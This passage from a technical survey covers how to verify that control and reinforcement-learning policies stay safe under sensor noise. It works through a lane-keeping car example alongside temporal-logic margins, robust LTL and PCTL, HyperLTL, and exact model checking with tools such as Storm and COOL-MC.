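They tested the method for re-chosen noise on three standard problems. In Tiger, an agent listens for a tiger behind one of two doors before opening one. In RockSample, a rover uses a noisy sensor to decide which rocks are worth sampling, and in Baby, a carer decides when to feed a baby that may cry for other reasons. The table gives the largest δ for each permitted loss of reward:

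| Problem | 5% loss | 25% loss | 45% loss | 85% loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tiger | 0.0031 | 0.0149 | 0.0260 | 0.0469 |
| RockSample (5 × 5 grid) | 0.1413 | 0.7063 | 1 | 1 |
| Baby | 0.0268 | 0.1405 | 0.2622 | 0.4980 |

The Tiger policy loses 5% of its reward when the probabilities shift by only about a third of a percentage point. The RockSample policy never loses more than 35%, even at δ = 1, so allowing a 45% loss places no limit on the noise.

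Assuming re-chosen noise is more pessimistic than assuming fixed noise, but the results differed little in these tests. Kraske and colleagues also sampled at least 100,000 fixed kernels at the extremes of each permitted range, and the worst of these caused the same loss as the worst re-chosen noise. The rover at the sandy corridor was an exception. For a 10% loss, its policy tolerated δ = 0.1078 with fixed noise and 0.1006 with re-chosen noise, still a small difference.

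The difference in the computation required was much larger. With re-chosen noise, the method handled a chain of 1.5 million states in about half an hour. With fixed noise, it ran out of memory on a version of Tiger with only 14 states, because the number of relevant parameters matters more than the number of states. It seems reasonable to try re-chosen noise first and use fixed noise only if the resulting tolerance is too small to be useful.

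A tolerance can also distinguish policies that look equally good under the expected noise. In another of Kraske and colleagues' examples, two policies inspect parts in a factory, and both let through about one in a hundred faulty parts. The first relies on a machine that is 99% accurate, and the second is designed for one that is about 90% accurate. The second policy tolerates much more measurement error before it exceeds a given limit on the rate of accepted faults. When that limit is close to one half, both policies tolerate any amount of measurement error.

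## Margins, degrees of truth and comparisons between runs

Temporal logicians also use the word "robustness" for three other ideas: a number that measures the margin by which a run satisfies a formula, a scale of truth values for formulas that are almost true, and formulas that compare several runs. A policy can be robust in any of these senses and still crash because of a noisy sensor.

### The margin of a run

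Signal temporal logic (STL) uses inequalities between numbers in place of atomic propositions. It also attaches time intervals to the temporal operators, so that it can express requirements like "the car stops within 3 seconds". Every formula has a margin, which is positive if the run satisfies the formula with room to spare and negative if the run violates it. Zhang, Kapoor and colleagues (2023), in *Investigating Robustness in Cyber-Physical Systems*, define the margin recursively. Here ρ(φ, t) is the margin of φ at step t, and I is an interval counted from t:

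| Formula | Margin at step t |
|---|---|
| μ(x) > 0 | μ(xₜ) |
| ¬φ | −ρ(φ, t) |
| φ ∧ ψ | the smaller of ρ(φ, t) and ρ(ψ, t) |
| φ ∨ ψ | the larger of ρ(φ, t) and ρ(ψ, t) |
| G_I φ | the lowest ρ(φ, t′) for t′ in t + I |
| F_I φ | the highest ρ(φ, t′) for t′ in t + I |
| φ U_I ψ | the highest value, over t₁ in t + I, of min{ρ(ψ, t₁), lowest ρ(φ, t₂) for t₂ from t to t₁} |

For the car at position x, "safe" becomes (x > 0) ∧ (x < 4). Its margin is the smaller of x and 4 − x, which is 2 at the centre, 1 at positions 1 and 3, and 0 at the kerbs. The margin of G safe is the lowest margin of "safe" over the run, so the noise-free lane-keeping car, which stays at the centre, has a margin of 2.

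A formula with a margin of exactly zero may be true or false. *Temporal-Logical Stochastic Processes* (Renganathan, 2026) gives the example of x ≥ 5 when x = 5. The inequality is true and its negation is false, but both have a margin of zero. Zhang and colleagues count a run as satisfying a formula if its margin is zero or more, so a crashed car with a margin of zero would pass. Defining "safe" as (x > 0.5) ∧ (x < 3.5) avoids this, because a crash then has a margin of −0.5.

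Most papers call this number the "robustness" of the formula. Zhang and colleagues call it the "STL satisfaction value" to avoid confusing it with a controller's ability to cope with errors. The distinction matters when sensors are noisy.

### What a margin guarantees

In *Robustness of Temporal Logic Specifications for Continuous-Time Signals*, Fainekos and Pappas (2009) start from two signals that satisfy the requirement that whenever the value drops below −10, it must rise above 10 within 2 time units. One signal does so easily and the other only just, and adding a little noise to the second makes it fail. They prove that if a signal satisfies a formula with margin ε, every signal that stays closer than ε to it also satisfies the formula.

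If two runs never differ by more than d, and each function μ changes by no more than its input does, then the margins of any formula on the two runs differ by at most d. Negation only flips the margin's sign, and the other operators take a minimum or maximum, which changes by at most d if every number in the list does. The condition on μ is needed because x > 0 and 10x > 0 mean the same thing, but the second has ten times the margin.

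The margin can understate how much change a run tolerates. *Robust Control for Signal Temporal Logic Specifications using Average Space Robustness* (2016) defines the "robustness degree" as how far one can perturb a run before the formula's truth value changes. The formula (x < 3) ∨ (x > 2) is true for every x, so no perturbation can make it false, but its margin at x = 2 is only 1.

A monitor can use this guarantee even when its sensor is noisy. If every reading is within ε of the true state, the sequence of readings is a run within ε of the true run. A margin above ε on the readings therefore proves that the true run satisfies the formula. Sure truth over a set of states gives the same kind of guarantee, but it does not measure how far the run is from violating the formula.

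### Noise that changes the run

It is tempting to use the margin for prediction as well. The noise-free car has a margin of 2 and the sensor errs by at most 1, so surely the car is safe? A second policy shows that this doesn't follow:

| Reading o | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lane-keeping policy | right | right | stay | left | left |
| Kerb-seeking policy | left | left | stay | right | right |

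Without noise, both cars stay at position 2 forever and have a margin of 2. A single error of size 1 can crash the kerb-seeking car in two steps. If it reads 1 at position 2, it moves left to position 1, where an accurate reading sends it left again into the kerb.

| Under off-by-one noise | Lane-keeping | Kerb-seeking |
|---|---|---|
| Margin of G safe without noise | 2 | 2 |
| Lowest margin with noise | 1 | 0 |
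| Chance of a crash within two steps, random noise | 0 | 0.18 |
| P(G safe), random noise | 1 | 0 |

The theorem covers small shifts in the recorded positions of a fixed run. But noise fed to a policy changes its actions and so produces a different run, which may differ from the original by much more than the sensor error.

Fainekos and Pappas state the extra condition needed for a prediction. If disturbances keep every run within δ of the noise-free run, and that run's margin is greater than δ, every run satisfies the formula. The lane-keeping car never gets more than 1 from the centre, so δ = 1 and its margin of 2 is enough. The kerb-seeking car can get 2 away, so its margin isn't enough. But δ depends on how the policy reacts to wrong readings, so finding it requires analysing the closed loop. In a model as small as the car's, someone who has listed the positions the car can reach can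 check directly whether they include a kerb, without using δ.

Zhang and colleagues avoid the mistake by putting the error into the system before computing the margin. They define a controller's robustness as the largest set of deviations under which every resulting run satisfies the formula, and they include sensor errors among the deviations. The margin is then only a score for individual runs, which is useful when searching for failures. In their introductory example, a controller that balances a pole on a cart lets the pole fall when the force on the cart is 20 instead of the expected 10.

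Renganathan relates the sensitivity of P(φ) to the probability that a random run's margin is near zero. This makes sense because a shift of at most d can change whether a run satisfies φ only if the run's margin is within d of zero. Here too, d has to be the shift in the run, not the size of the observation noise. No noise-free run of the kerb-seeking car has a margin within 1 of zero, yet off-by-one noise lowers P(G safe) from 1 to 0.

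Averaging the margins can also hide crashes. Suppose one policy stays at the centre in 60% of runs and crashes in the other 40%, while another always drives safely at position 1. The average margins are 1.2 and 1, so the policy that crashes scores higher.

### Five truth values for "always"

A formula like G p is false if p fails once, and equally false if p never holds. Robust LTL, which Paulo Tabuada and Daniel Neider introduced in 2016, tells such cases apart. It gives G p a truth value of four bits, which record whether G p, F G p, G F p and F p hold in ordinary LTL:

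| Value of G p | Meaning |
|---|---|
| 1111 | p always holds |
| 0111 | p fails, but only finitely often |
| 0011 | p fails infinitely often and holds infinitely often |
| 0001 | p holds at least once, but only finitely often |
| 0000 | p never holds |

Only 1111 counts as true, and the other values are increasingly serious degrees of false. As Nayak, Neider and Zimmermann (2022) explain in *Robustness-by-Construction Synthesis*, the point of the scale is how it treats implication. The formula φ → ψ has the value 1111 if ψ is at least as true as φ, and otherwise the value of ψ. If φ is an assumption and ψ a guarantee, the formula is therefore true as long as the guarantee fails no worse than the assumption.

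The specification G exact → G centre requires the car to stay at the centre if every reading equals the true position. Both car policies do so, and therefore both satisfy the specification in ordinary LTL under any noise. Robust LTL distinguishes them. If the sensor makes one off-by-one error and is exact from then on, the assumption G exact has the value 0111. The lane-keeping car leaves the centre for one step and returns, so the guarantee G centre also has the value 0111 and the implication is true. The kerb-seeking car crashes and never returns, so the guarantee and the implication both have the value 0001.

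The lane-keeping policy satisfies the robust implication under every sequence of off-by-one errors. Each exact reading puts the car at the centre on the next step, so if exact readings keep occurring, the car keeps returning to the centre.

In robust LTL, ¬φ has the value 1111 (fully true) whenever φ is less than fully true. Rewriting φ → ψ as ¬φ ∨ ψ, which is valid in ordinary logic, would therefore make the implication fully true after any breach of φ, regardless of ψ.

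Robust LTL's degrees of truth are less useful when damage is permanent. Under random off-by-two noise, the earlier formula G within-1 → G safe was true of every policy, even one that always goes right. Robust LTL instead gives that policy 0001. G within-1 gets 0011 because small errors keep recurring alongside large ones, but G safe gets 0001 because a crashed car is safe only finitely often. The lane-keeping car also eventually crashes under this noise and gets the same 0001. The weak-until formula distinguishes the two policies because it requires safety only up to the first large error.

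Robust LTL also measures only how often a proposition fails, and does so coarsely. An error of 1 and an error of 4 both make "exact" false. After a single wrong reading, the car could spend a million steps away from the centre and still meet the specification, because robust LTL treats one failure the same as any other finite number of failures. As with ordinary implication, a policy can weaken the requirement it has to meet by making its own readings wrong.

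### What the extra truth values cost

Checking an LTL formula of length n takes time that grows roughly as 2ⁿ. Tabuada's research poster *A science of CPS robustness* gives a bound of 5ⁿ for robust LTL (CPS stands for cyber-physical systems, machines under software control). If a formula has no "release" operator and no robust implication below the top level, at most four ordinary LTL checks are enough, and the growth is between 2ⁿ and 3ⁿ.

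In practice the overhead was smaller still. The poster reports eight checks of a telephone system model using a tool called Evrostos. These took between 1.03 and 3.5 times as long as the ordinary LTL checks. Seven of the eight formulas were false in LTL. Robust LTL gave four of them the value 0001 and three the value 0011, which gave engineers some indication of how badly each one failed.

Nayak and colleagues study how to build a controller from such a formula. A standard winning strategy guarantees some truth value against an adversarial environment, but need not achieve a higher one when the environment plays badly. Their "adaptive" strategies use the environment's mistakes to aim for a higher value. Computing one takes doubly exponential time, as it does for ordinary LTL. Adaptive strategies suit noise because it is rarely adversarial, but in these games the controller sees every move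 correctly, so there is no sensor error.

For random noise, Zimmermann (2023), in *Robust Probabilistic Temporal Logics*, extends PCTL in the same way. The value of P≥0.9[G p] has its first bit set if p always holds with probability at least 0.9, its second if p holds from some point on with probability at least 0.9, and so on. Under random off-by-one noise, consider

P≥0.9[G exact] → P≥0.95[G centre]

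For the lane-keeping car, both sides of the implication have the value 0011, so it is true. For the kerb-seeking car, the right side has the value 0001, and so does the implication.

Zimmermann proves that robust PCTL, like PCTL, can be checked in polynomial time. The algorithm works through the formula from the inside out and finds, for each subformula and each truth value, the states where the subformula has at least that value. For "always", for example, this reduces to checking whether a run is in a given set of states at every step, from some point on, infinitely often, or at least once. An automaton with at most three states can check each of these four conditions. A robust version of PCTL*, a richer logic that allows LTL formulas inside P, is also no harder to check than PCTL* itself.

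These logics assign degrees of truth to violations over time but not to missed probability thresholds. Suppose a sensor is always exact in 89% of runs and never exact in the other 11%. None of the four probabilities reaches 0.9, so P≥0.9[G exact] has the value 0000, and the implication is true even if the car crashes in every run. If the sensor were always exact in 90% of runs, the implication would require P≥0.95[G centre] to hold in full.

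### Comparing runs with and without noise

Another way to express robustness is to say that noise makes no difference to safety. This is a hyperproperty, a property of a whole set of runs rather than of each run separately. HyperLTL extends LTL with variables for runs, and marks each proposition with the run that it describes:

∀r ∀r′. G exact_r → G (safe_r ↔ safe_r′)

In words, if run r has exact readings throughout, then every other run r′ is safe at exactly the same steps as r. Under off-by-one noise, the lane-keeping policy satisfies this condition, but the kerb-seeking policy doesn't.

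No LTL formula can express this comparison. A policy that always stays at position 2 satisfies the comparison because all its runs are safe, and a policy that always goes right satisfies it because all its runs crash at step 2. A third policy, which tosses a coin at the start and follows one or the other, has exactly the runs of the first two combined. Any LTL formula that holds on all runs of the first two policies therefore holds on all runs of the third. But the third policy violates the comparison, because some of its runs crash and others don't.

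The example also reveals a weakness in the comparison. Noise has no effect on the coin-tossing policy, which violates the formula only because its own coin makes runs differ. An icy road would do the same. One remedy is to ask only that every noisy run has some noise-free counterpart:

∀r′ ∃r. G exact_r ∧ G (safe_r ↔ safe_r′)

The coin-tossing policy satisfies this version. A policy whose crash probability rises from 0.001 to 0.5 under noise would also satisfy it, if its crashes under noise happen at steps where a noise-free crash is also possible. HyperLTL compares runs but not their probabilities, so it cannot replace a bound on the change in P(G safe).

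The policy that always goes right satisfies both formulas, as it does every requirement that only compares runs. Adding G safe_r to the conclusion of the first formula would rule this policy out, but the formula would then just require every run to be safe. Plain LTL can already express that as G safe, checked under worst-case noise. Hyperproperties are needed for questions about the difference noise makes.

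When all the quantifiers are "for all", one can check the formula by pairing the model with a copy of itself. For the car, this gives 25 pairs of positions, and ordinary LTL can describe runs of the pair. Checking a formula that mixes "for all" with "there exists" is much harder.

### Robot plans that tolerate errors

Wang, Nalluri and Pajic (2019), in *Hyperproperties for Robotics*, use HyperLTL to plan paths for a mobile robot on a grid with obstacles. Their general robustness formula asks for a run r such that every run close to r also achieves the goal:

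∃r ∀r′. (close starts ∧ close actions) → (φ_r ∧ φ_r′)

They test two kinds of error. In one, the robot may start anywhere in a given region, and the same list of actions must still reach the goal. In the other, a fault may replace one action with any other. (Their specific formulas for these cases join the closeness condition with "and" instead of "implies". Read literally, they would require every run of the robot to be close to r.)

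A plan can tolerate an error about the starting room but not an error in its actions. For example, in a building with a three-by-two grid of rooms, going up and then right reaches one of the two goal rooms from either of two starting rooms, but fails if a fault replaces either action.

Wang and colleagues translate the formula and the grid into constraints for a general-purpose solver, Z3. Planning times rose steeply with the size of the grid:

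| Grid | Steps allowed | Uncertain start | One replaced action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 × 10 | 20 | 0.24 s | 0.15 s |
| 20 × 20 | 40 | 4.7 s | 5.5 s |
| 40 × 40 | 80 | 49 s | 38 s |
| 60 × 60 | 120 | 320 s | 306 s |

On the 10 × 10 grid, the robust paths kept away from the obstacles. But these paths are open-loop plans, fixed lists of actions that the robot carries out without reading a sensor, so sensor noise can't affect them. Noise may cause a policy that reads its sensor at every step to take many wrong actions in a row, and a guarantee for one replaced action doesn't cover that.

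### Learning from HyperLTL formulas

Two recent methods train policies on HyperLTL formulas, mainly to coordinate several agents. In an example from *HYPRL* (Hsu, Rafieioskouei and Bonakdarpour, 2025), a medic must not enter a burning cell until a firefighter has put the fire out, so the formula has to refer to both agents' runs. It requires a suitable run of the medic for every run of the firefighter. The method, HypRL, treats the medic's run as a function of the firefighter's, learns both together, and uses the formula's margin as the reward.

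The agents in HypRL's experiments observe the state fully. The tasks were reaching goals on a grid without colliding, collecting undersea treasure, fighting the wildfire, and a matching puzzle known as the Post correspondence problem. On the grids, Hsu and colleagues added HypRL to a standard algorithm, CQ-learning, and compared it with the same algorithm under a shield, a component that blocks unsafe actions. The table gives average steps to the goal and average collisions after 1,000 training episodes:

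| Map | CQ-learning alone | With a shield | With HypRL |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISR | 28.0 steps, 0.19 collisions | 17.4 steps, 0 collisions | 7.6 steps, 0.25 collisions |
| Pentagon | 36.5 steps, 0.28 collisions | 75.2 steps, 0 collisions | 11.9 steps, 0.53 collisions |
| SUNY | 12.0 steps, 0.01 collisions | 11.5 steps, 0 collisions | 12.5 steps, 0 collisions |
| MIT | 41.3 steps, 0.20 collisions | 33.5 steps, 0 collisions | 23.2 steps, 0 collisions |

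HypRL usually found much shorter routes. Its formula requires that the agents never collide, but they did collide on two of the four maps, even with perfect observations. The collision figures for those two maps are too uncertain to tell whether HypRL was worse than CQ-learning alone. Training on a formula's margin evidently doesn't ensure that the trained policy satisfies the formula, so someone still has to check whether it does.

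*HYPOLE* (Rafieioskouei, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) extends the approach to agents that each see only part of the situation, and comes closest to a test with sensor noise. One of its benchmarks is MessySMAC, a set of battles from the video game StarCraft II. *Attention-Based Recurrence for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning under Stochastic Partial Observability* (2023), which introduced the benchmark, describes its noise as flipping the sign of measured values with a fixed probability. An enemy three units to the right can appear three units to the left, an error of six units. Rafieioskouei and colleagues set the probability to 0.15.

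HyPOLE's formulas describe tactics, such as concentrating fire on one enemy or moving healers towards wounded allies. On one noisy map, two of the learning algorithms won up to 25% of battles with HyPOLE and none with the benchmark's usual rewards. On another, a third algorithm won up to about 35% with HyPOLE and under 10% without it. So the formulas were still useful for training when observations were noisy.

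These results compare two ways of training under the same noise by win rate, which is not the probability of satisfying a safety formula. They don't measure how much the noise hurt a given policy, because Rafieioskouei and colleagues didn't run the same trained policies with and without it. Comparing win rates between the noisy and ordinary benchmarks wouldn't isolate the effect of the noise either, because the noisy battles also have more random starting positions than the ordinary ones.

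Noise can also violate an assumption of HyPOLE's optimality theorem. During training, HyPOLE computes the margin on the path that best explains an agent's observations, and the theorem assumes that the agent actually took this path. If flipped signs make a false path look more plausible than the true one, HyPOLE computes the reward from the false path.

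## Exact checking when the noise is random

Given the probability of every sensor error, a model checker can compute P(φ) for a trained policy directly instead of estimating it from sampled runs. The computation has five steps:

1. Average the policy over the readings possible in each state.
2. Build the induced Markov chain from the start state.
3. Translate the formula into an automaton and run it alongside the chain.
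4. Find the sets of states in which runs can end up, and pick out those that satisfy the formula.
5. Solve a system of linear equations for the probability of reaching them.

### Averaging the policy and building the chain

The first step gives the disturbed policy ⟨π, Z⟩ introduced with the noise models, whose probability of action a in state s is

Σₒ Z(o | s) · π(a | o)

Take the car at position 1 under random off-by-two noise. Its sensor reads 0 with probability 0.15, 1 with probability 0.7, 2 with probability 0.1 and 3 with probability 0.05. The policy goes right at readings 0 and 1, stays at 2 and goes left at 3. The averaged policy is:

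| True position | Left | Stay | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 | 0.1 | 0.85 |
| 2 | 0.15 | 0.7 | 0.15 |
| 3 | 0.85 | 0.1 | 0.05 |

If the policy is a neural network, a program feeds it each possible reading and adds up the outputs, weighted by the probability of each reading. The number of layers doesn't matter, but a state with thousands of possible readings requires thousands of queries to the network.

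The program then builds the chain outwards from s₀ as it does without noise, except that it follows every action whose averaged probability is positive. From position 2 the car can reach 1 and 3, and from there the kerbs, so the chain has five states instead of the one it has without noise. Noise can make a policy visit states it would otherwise never reach, which reduces the main advantage of building the chain this way.

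### From a formula to a reachability problem

Because a computer can't inspect infinite runs one by one, the standard solution is to translate the LTL formula into a deterministic Rabin automaton that accepts exactly the runs satisfying it. Every LTL formula has such an automaton. The automaton reads a run's labels one at a time and has one or more pairs of state sets, (B, G). It accepts the run if, for at least one pair, it visits B only finitely many times and G infinitely many times.

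The automaton and the Markov chain then run together as a product. *Online Monitoring ω-Regular Properties in Unknown Markov Chains* (2020) defines the product's states as pairs (s, q) of a chain state and an automaton state. The product moves from (s, q) to (s′, q′) with the chain's probability of moving from s to s′ if the automaton moves from q to q′ when it reads L(s′), and with probability zero otherwise. Since the automaton is deterministic, adding it records the run's history without changing any probabilities.

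Suppose we want the probability that the car at some point visits both sides of the centre. If "left-side" is true at position 1 and "right-side" at position 3, the formula is

F left-side ∧ F right-side

The car's position alone doesn't determine this, because a car at the centre may have visited neither side, only one, only the other, or both. The automaton has one state for each of these four cases, and the product has 12 reachable states.

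*Runtime Verification for LTL in Stochastic Systems* (2025) defines a bottom component as a largest set of states that can all reach one another and that no run can leave. A run almost surely ends up in a bottom component and visits all of its states infinitely often (*Probabilistic Strategy Logic with Degrees of Observability*, 2024), which is why G F centre had probability 1 under random off-by-one noise. Whether the automaton accepts therefore depends only on which component the run enters. A component is accepting if, for some pair (B, G), it contains no state from B and at least one from G. P(φ) is then the probability of reaching an accepting bottom component, an equation that *Faster Statistical Model Checking for Unbounded Temporal Properties* (2015) calls the crux of the method.

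In the example, there are four bottom components, each consisting of a crashed car looping at a kerb. In two of them, the car visited both sides before it crashed, and these are accepting. Let x be the probability of success for a car at position 1 that has not yet visited position 3, and let y be the same probability for a car that has returned to the centre. Then

x = 0.85y + 0.1x

y = 0.15x + 0.7y + 0.15

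The final 0.15 is the probability of moving to position 3, which completes the task. The solution is x = 17/19 and y = 18/19. The car eventually leaves the centre, and the two sides are mirror images, so P(φ) = 17/19, or about 0.89.

The automaton can be very large. *Probabilistic Hyperproperties of Markov Decision Processes* (2020) gives a size of 2^(2^O(n)) for a formula of length n. Safety properties can use a simpler automaton, which has no transition for a label that completes a bad prefix and accepts every run on which it never gets stuck. For G safe, one state is enough, and the chain alone gives the answer. The published checks of trained policies described below mostly test simple properties like this one, so the size of the chain limits them more than the size of the formula does.

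### How long the car stays safe

Under random off-by-two noise, the only bottom components of the car's chain are the two kerbs, so P(G safe) = 0. A useful requirement must therefore cover a fixed number of steps, called the horizon. The formula G≤k safe means "the car is safe for the next k steps".

Positions 1 and 3 carry the same risk, so we can group them as "off-centre". Let c(k) be the probability of a crash within k steps from the centre, and o(k) the same probability from off-centre. Both are zero for k = 0, and the table of averaged actions gives

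c(k+1) = 0.7c(k) + 0.3o(k)

o(k+1) = 0.05 + 0.1o(k) + 0.85c(k)

Now suppose an engineer eliminates the errors of size 1, which can never crash the car on their own. The sensor is then off by +2 or −2 with probability 0.05 each, and is otherwise exact. The equations become

c(k+1) = 0.9c(k) + 0.1o(k)

o(k+1) = 0.05 + 0.95c(k)

| | All errors | Only errors of size 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Crash within 2 steps | 0.015 | 0.005 |
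| Crash within 10 steps | 0.110 | 0.041 |
| Crash within 100 steps | 0.717 | 0.364 |
| Crash within 1,000 steps | 0.999997 | 0.990 |
| Mean number of steps to a crash | 80 | 220 |

Removing the small, seemingly harmless errors makes the car last almost three times as long. The car can crash only when it is off-centre, where each step has a crash probability of 0.05, so with either sensor it spends an average of 20 steps off-centre before crashing. The small errors push the car off-centre more often, so it crashes sooner. It spends a quarter of its steps off-centre with them and one in eleven without them.

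Whether the policy is "90% safe" depends on the horizon, the number of steps over which it must stay safe. With all the errors, P(G≤k safe) ≥ 0.9 holds only for horizons of up to 9 steps. With only the large errors, it holds for up to 23 steps.

### When the answer is exact

The calculation is exact if the policy is memoryless, the errors at different steps are independent given the true states, and the probabilities in Z and T are correct. If either of the first two conditions fails, the state has to include more information, such as the policy's memory or the earlier errors that affect the current one. If the probabilities are wrong, the result is exact only for a model that doesn't match the car.

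The small chain can be very misleading when errors persist. Suppose that at each step the sensor repeats its previous error with probability 0.5, and otherwise draws a new one from the usual off-by-two table. The error probabilities at any single step are unchanged, so averaging the policy gives the same chain and the same mean of 80 steps, but the true mean is about 37. An error of +2 sends the car from the centre to position 1, and if the error persists, the car hits the kerb on the next step. The probability of a crash within two steps is 0.0575, almost four times as high as before.

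To get this right, the chain must track the latest error as well as the position. A car that hasn't crashed then has 15 possible position-error pairs instead of 3 positions. An error that never changes crashes the car in only 10% of runs, so more persistence isn't always worse.

Checking a policy with memory requires tracking pairs of a state and a memory node, as in the product chain of Kraske and colleagues. In their definition, the controller's memory update covers only readings that are possible under the expected sensor model, because designers and solvers usually specify nothing else. If a check is repeated with a different sensor that can produce other readings, someone must first decide what the controller does with them. This problem doesn't arise with a neural network, which always outputs some action, though it may be a poor one.

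As for wrong probabilities, the car is simple enough for a formula. If each error of size 2 has probability p and each error of size 1 has probability q, the mean number of steps to a crash is

(1/p) · (1 + (1 − q) / (2(p + q)))

With q = 0.1, this gives 80 steps for p = 0.05, but 105 for p = 0.04 and 64 for p = 0.06. An engineer would need a lot of sensor data to tell these values of p apart.

### Storm and COOL-MC

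Storm is an open-source model checker that carries out the last steps of this procedure. It accepts models in several formats, including Python code and the PRISM language, in which a model is a list of commands with conditions and probabilities. With the noise already averaged in, the command for the car at position 1 is

`[] x=1 -> 0.85:(x'=2) + 0.1:(x'=1) + 0.05:(x'=0);`

and the query `P=? [F<=100 "crash"]` asks for the probability of a crash within 100 steps.

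Storm can also merge states that behave identically, as we did with positions 1 and 3. In the board game that Volk and colleagues use as their example, merging removes 95% of the states. By default, Storm solves the equations numerically to a precision of 10⁻⁶, so "exact" here means exact up to a small numerical error. When Volk and colleagues loosened the precision to 0.1, the computed chance of winning their game fell from 0.631 to 0.582.

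COOL-MC supplies the chain. The original *COOL-MC* tool paper from 2022 shows how much building only the reachable part can save on a laptop with 8 GB of memory:

| Environment | States in the MDP | States in the chain | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taxi that must not run out of fuel | 8,576 | 252 | checked in 5 seconds |
| Avoiding two obstacles, 10 × 10 grid | 1,077,628 | 1,000,000 | checked in 56 minutes |
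| Avoiding two obstacles, 12 × 12 grid | 3,148,444 | 2,985,984 | failed |

The taxi's policy avoids most of the states. Fixing the policy in the obstacle game removes few states, but it cuts the transitions on the 10 × 10 grid from 119 million to 29 million, enough to make the check possible. Building the chain took 3,106 seconds, and checking it took 226 seconds.

Computing probabilities is especially valuable when failures are rare. A March 2026 *COOL-MC* study checks a policy that schedules repairs for three bridges with a shared budget. The full MDP has 156,579 states, and the chain for bridge failure has 27,856. The policy lets a bridge fail within 20 years with probability 0.035, and it exhausts its budget with probability 0.0000012. Ten thousand simulated runs would almost certainly contain no case of an exhausted budget. (The bridges' rates of decay are invented, so these numbers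 describe the policy in its model and not any real bridges.)

A policy that usually picks the right action can still violate its specification. In *Weight-Space Programming of Policies and Their Verification via Model Checking*, a language model writes the weights of small policy networks and then repairs them. One repair raised a network's agreement with the optimal actions to 98.4%, but the repaired network violated its safety requirement. Checking with Storm revealed the violation, and another round of repair fixed it.

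COOL-MC can also change the policy's observations without changing the environment. In the bridge study, one test coarsened the condition rating of the first bridge from ten levels to three, and the failure probability barely changed, from 0.03547 to 0.03542. In another test, the policy's input always indicated the last four years of the plan, and the failure probability rose to 0.075. Both distortions are fixed, so each true state still produces a single reading.

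Random errors would be realistic for bridges, because inspectors' ratings of the same component can differ by several points. The study assumes perfect ratings because data on inspection errors are rarely available. With such data, one could check the policy on pairs (s, o) of state and observation. For the car under off-by-two noise, there are 13 such pairs before a crash, instead of 3 positions. Averaging the policy over the noise first keeps the chain smaller but requires a checker that accepts policies with random actions.

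### Checking policies that act at random

COOL-MC originally assumed that a randomized policy always takes its most likely action. Gross and Spieker (2024), in *Probabilistic Model Checking of Stochastic Reinforcement Learning Policies*, used the policy's true action probabilities instead. Their method follows every action with positive probability and weights the resulting transitions by these probabilities, which is the usual way to build the Markov chain induced by a randomized policy.

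The lane example shows why the shortcut is dangerous under noise. The most likely action at every position is the one the car would take without noise, so a checker using the shortcut would conclude that the car never crashes. In fact, it eventually crashes with probability 1. Gross and Spieker found the same reversal in one of their three games:

| Game and question | Most likely action only | True action probabilities |
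|---|---|---|
| Freeway: does the chicken cross the road? | 0.7 (123 states, 2.5 s) | 0.7 (496 states, 11 s) |
| Avoidance: is there a collision within 100 steps? | 0.84 (625 states, 1.5 s) | 0.84 (15,625 states, 1,325 s) |
| Crazy Climber: is there ever a collision? | 0.0 (8,192 states, 146 s) | 1.0 (40,960 states, 1,313 s) |

The Crazy Climber query has no time limit, so even a small chance of a bad move at each step could raise the computed probability to 1. A check over a fixed number of steps would have shown whether the policy is dangerous or just imperfect.

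Getting the correct answer requires a larger chain. In the Avoidance game, the number of states grew 25-fold and the time almost 900-fold. Almost all of this time went into building the chain. Without a policy to query, Storm built and checked the complete Crazy Climber model, with the same 40,960 states, in 0.4 seconds. Sensor noise turns a deterministic policy into a randomized one, so adding it to a COOL-MC model should cause similar growth.

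### Noise inside a quantum policy

QVerifier, the method in *Formal Verification of Noisy Quantum Reinforcement Learning Policies* (December 2025), includes hardware noise in the transition probabilities. The policies are small quantum circuits. Each circuit receives the true state, but faulty gates disturb its computation of the action, so the noise is in the policy rather than in a sensor.

On real hardware, one would have to run the circuit many times to estimate its action probabilities. QVerifier simulates it instead. It encodes the state, applies the circuit with noise after every gate, and tracks the result as a density matrix, a table that describes a quantum state together with any uncertainty about it. The entries on the diagonal are the probabilities of the measurement outcomes. For example, bit-flip noise with probability p changes a density matrix ρ to

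(1 − p)ρ + pXρX

where X is the operation that swaps 0 and 1. The noisy action probabilities then take the place of π(a | s) in the induced chain, and Storm does the rest.

Sensor noise enters the chain at the same place, but a faulty gate or steering motor can also cause actions that the policy would not take for any permitted sensor reading.

Without gate noise, the quantum policies did slightly worse than ordinary neural ones trained in a similar way:

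| Question | States in the chain | Quantum policy | Neural policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freeway: does the chicken cross the road? | 496 | 0.621 | 0.7 |
| Frozen Lake: does the agent reach the goal? | 17 | 0.03 | 0.04 |
| Frozen Lake: does it move along the top edge and fall into the water? | 8 | 0.124 | 0.061 |
| Ski: does the skier reach the goal? | 7 | 0.437 | 0.45 |

The paper then varies the noise. Bit flips lowered the chance of reaching the goal in every environment, and depolarizing noise, which pushes the circuit towards complete randomness, did the most damage overall. But a little amplitude damping, in which the circuit loses energy, improved the Ski policy enough to beat the neural one by 27%. More damping removed the benefit. Noise could help because the policies were weak to begin with. If a policy favours a bad action, noise that shifts probability to other actions can improve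 it. The same could happen with sensor noise, so a check should compute the effect of noise rather than assume it is harmful.

These results are exact for the simulated noise. For a policy trained on physical hardware, the paper calls the model an idealized approximation, because nobody knows the hardware's noise exactly. The model also can't represent noise that changes over time, such as thermal relaxation, for the same reason that the car's small chain can't represent a persistent sensor error. The density matrix for n quantum bits has 2ⁿ rows and columns, so the method works only for small circuits.

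### A chain estimated from a robot's runs

When no model of the world is available, one can estimate a small chain from observed runs. *Dependability Analysis of Deep Reinforcement Learning based Robotics and Autonomous Systems* (Dong, Zhao and Huang, 2021) does this for a small wheeled robot that steers around obstacles using laser distance readings. Unlike the two previous studies, it includes sensor noise, adding Gaussian errors to the readings with a standard deviation σ between 0.1 and 2.0.

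Their chain has only five states. Four are ranges of distance to the nearest obstacle, the farthest being "more than 3 metres", and the fifth is a crash. They sampled 300 runs at each noise level and estimated the probability of moving from one state to another as the fraction of moves out of the first state that led to the second. A model checker then used the chain to compute several quantities. "Safety" is the probability of finishing the mission without a crash. "Robustness" is the probability that a robot that has come dangerously close to an obstacle still finishes.

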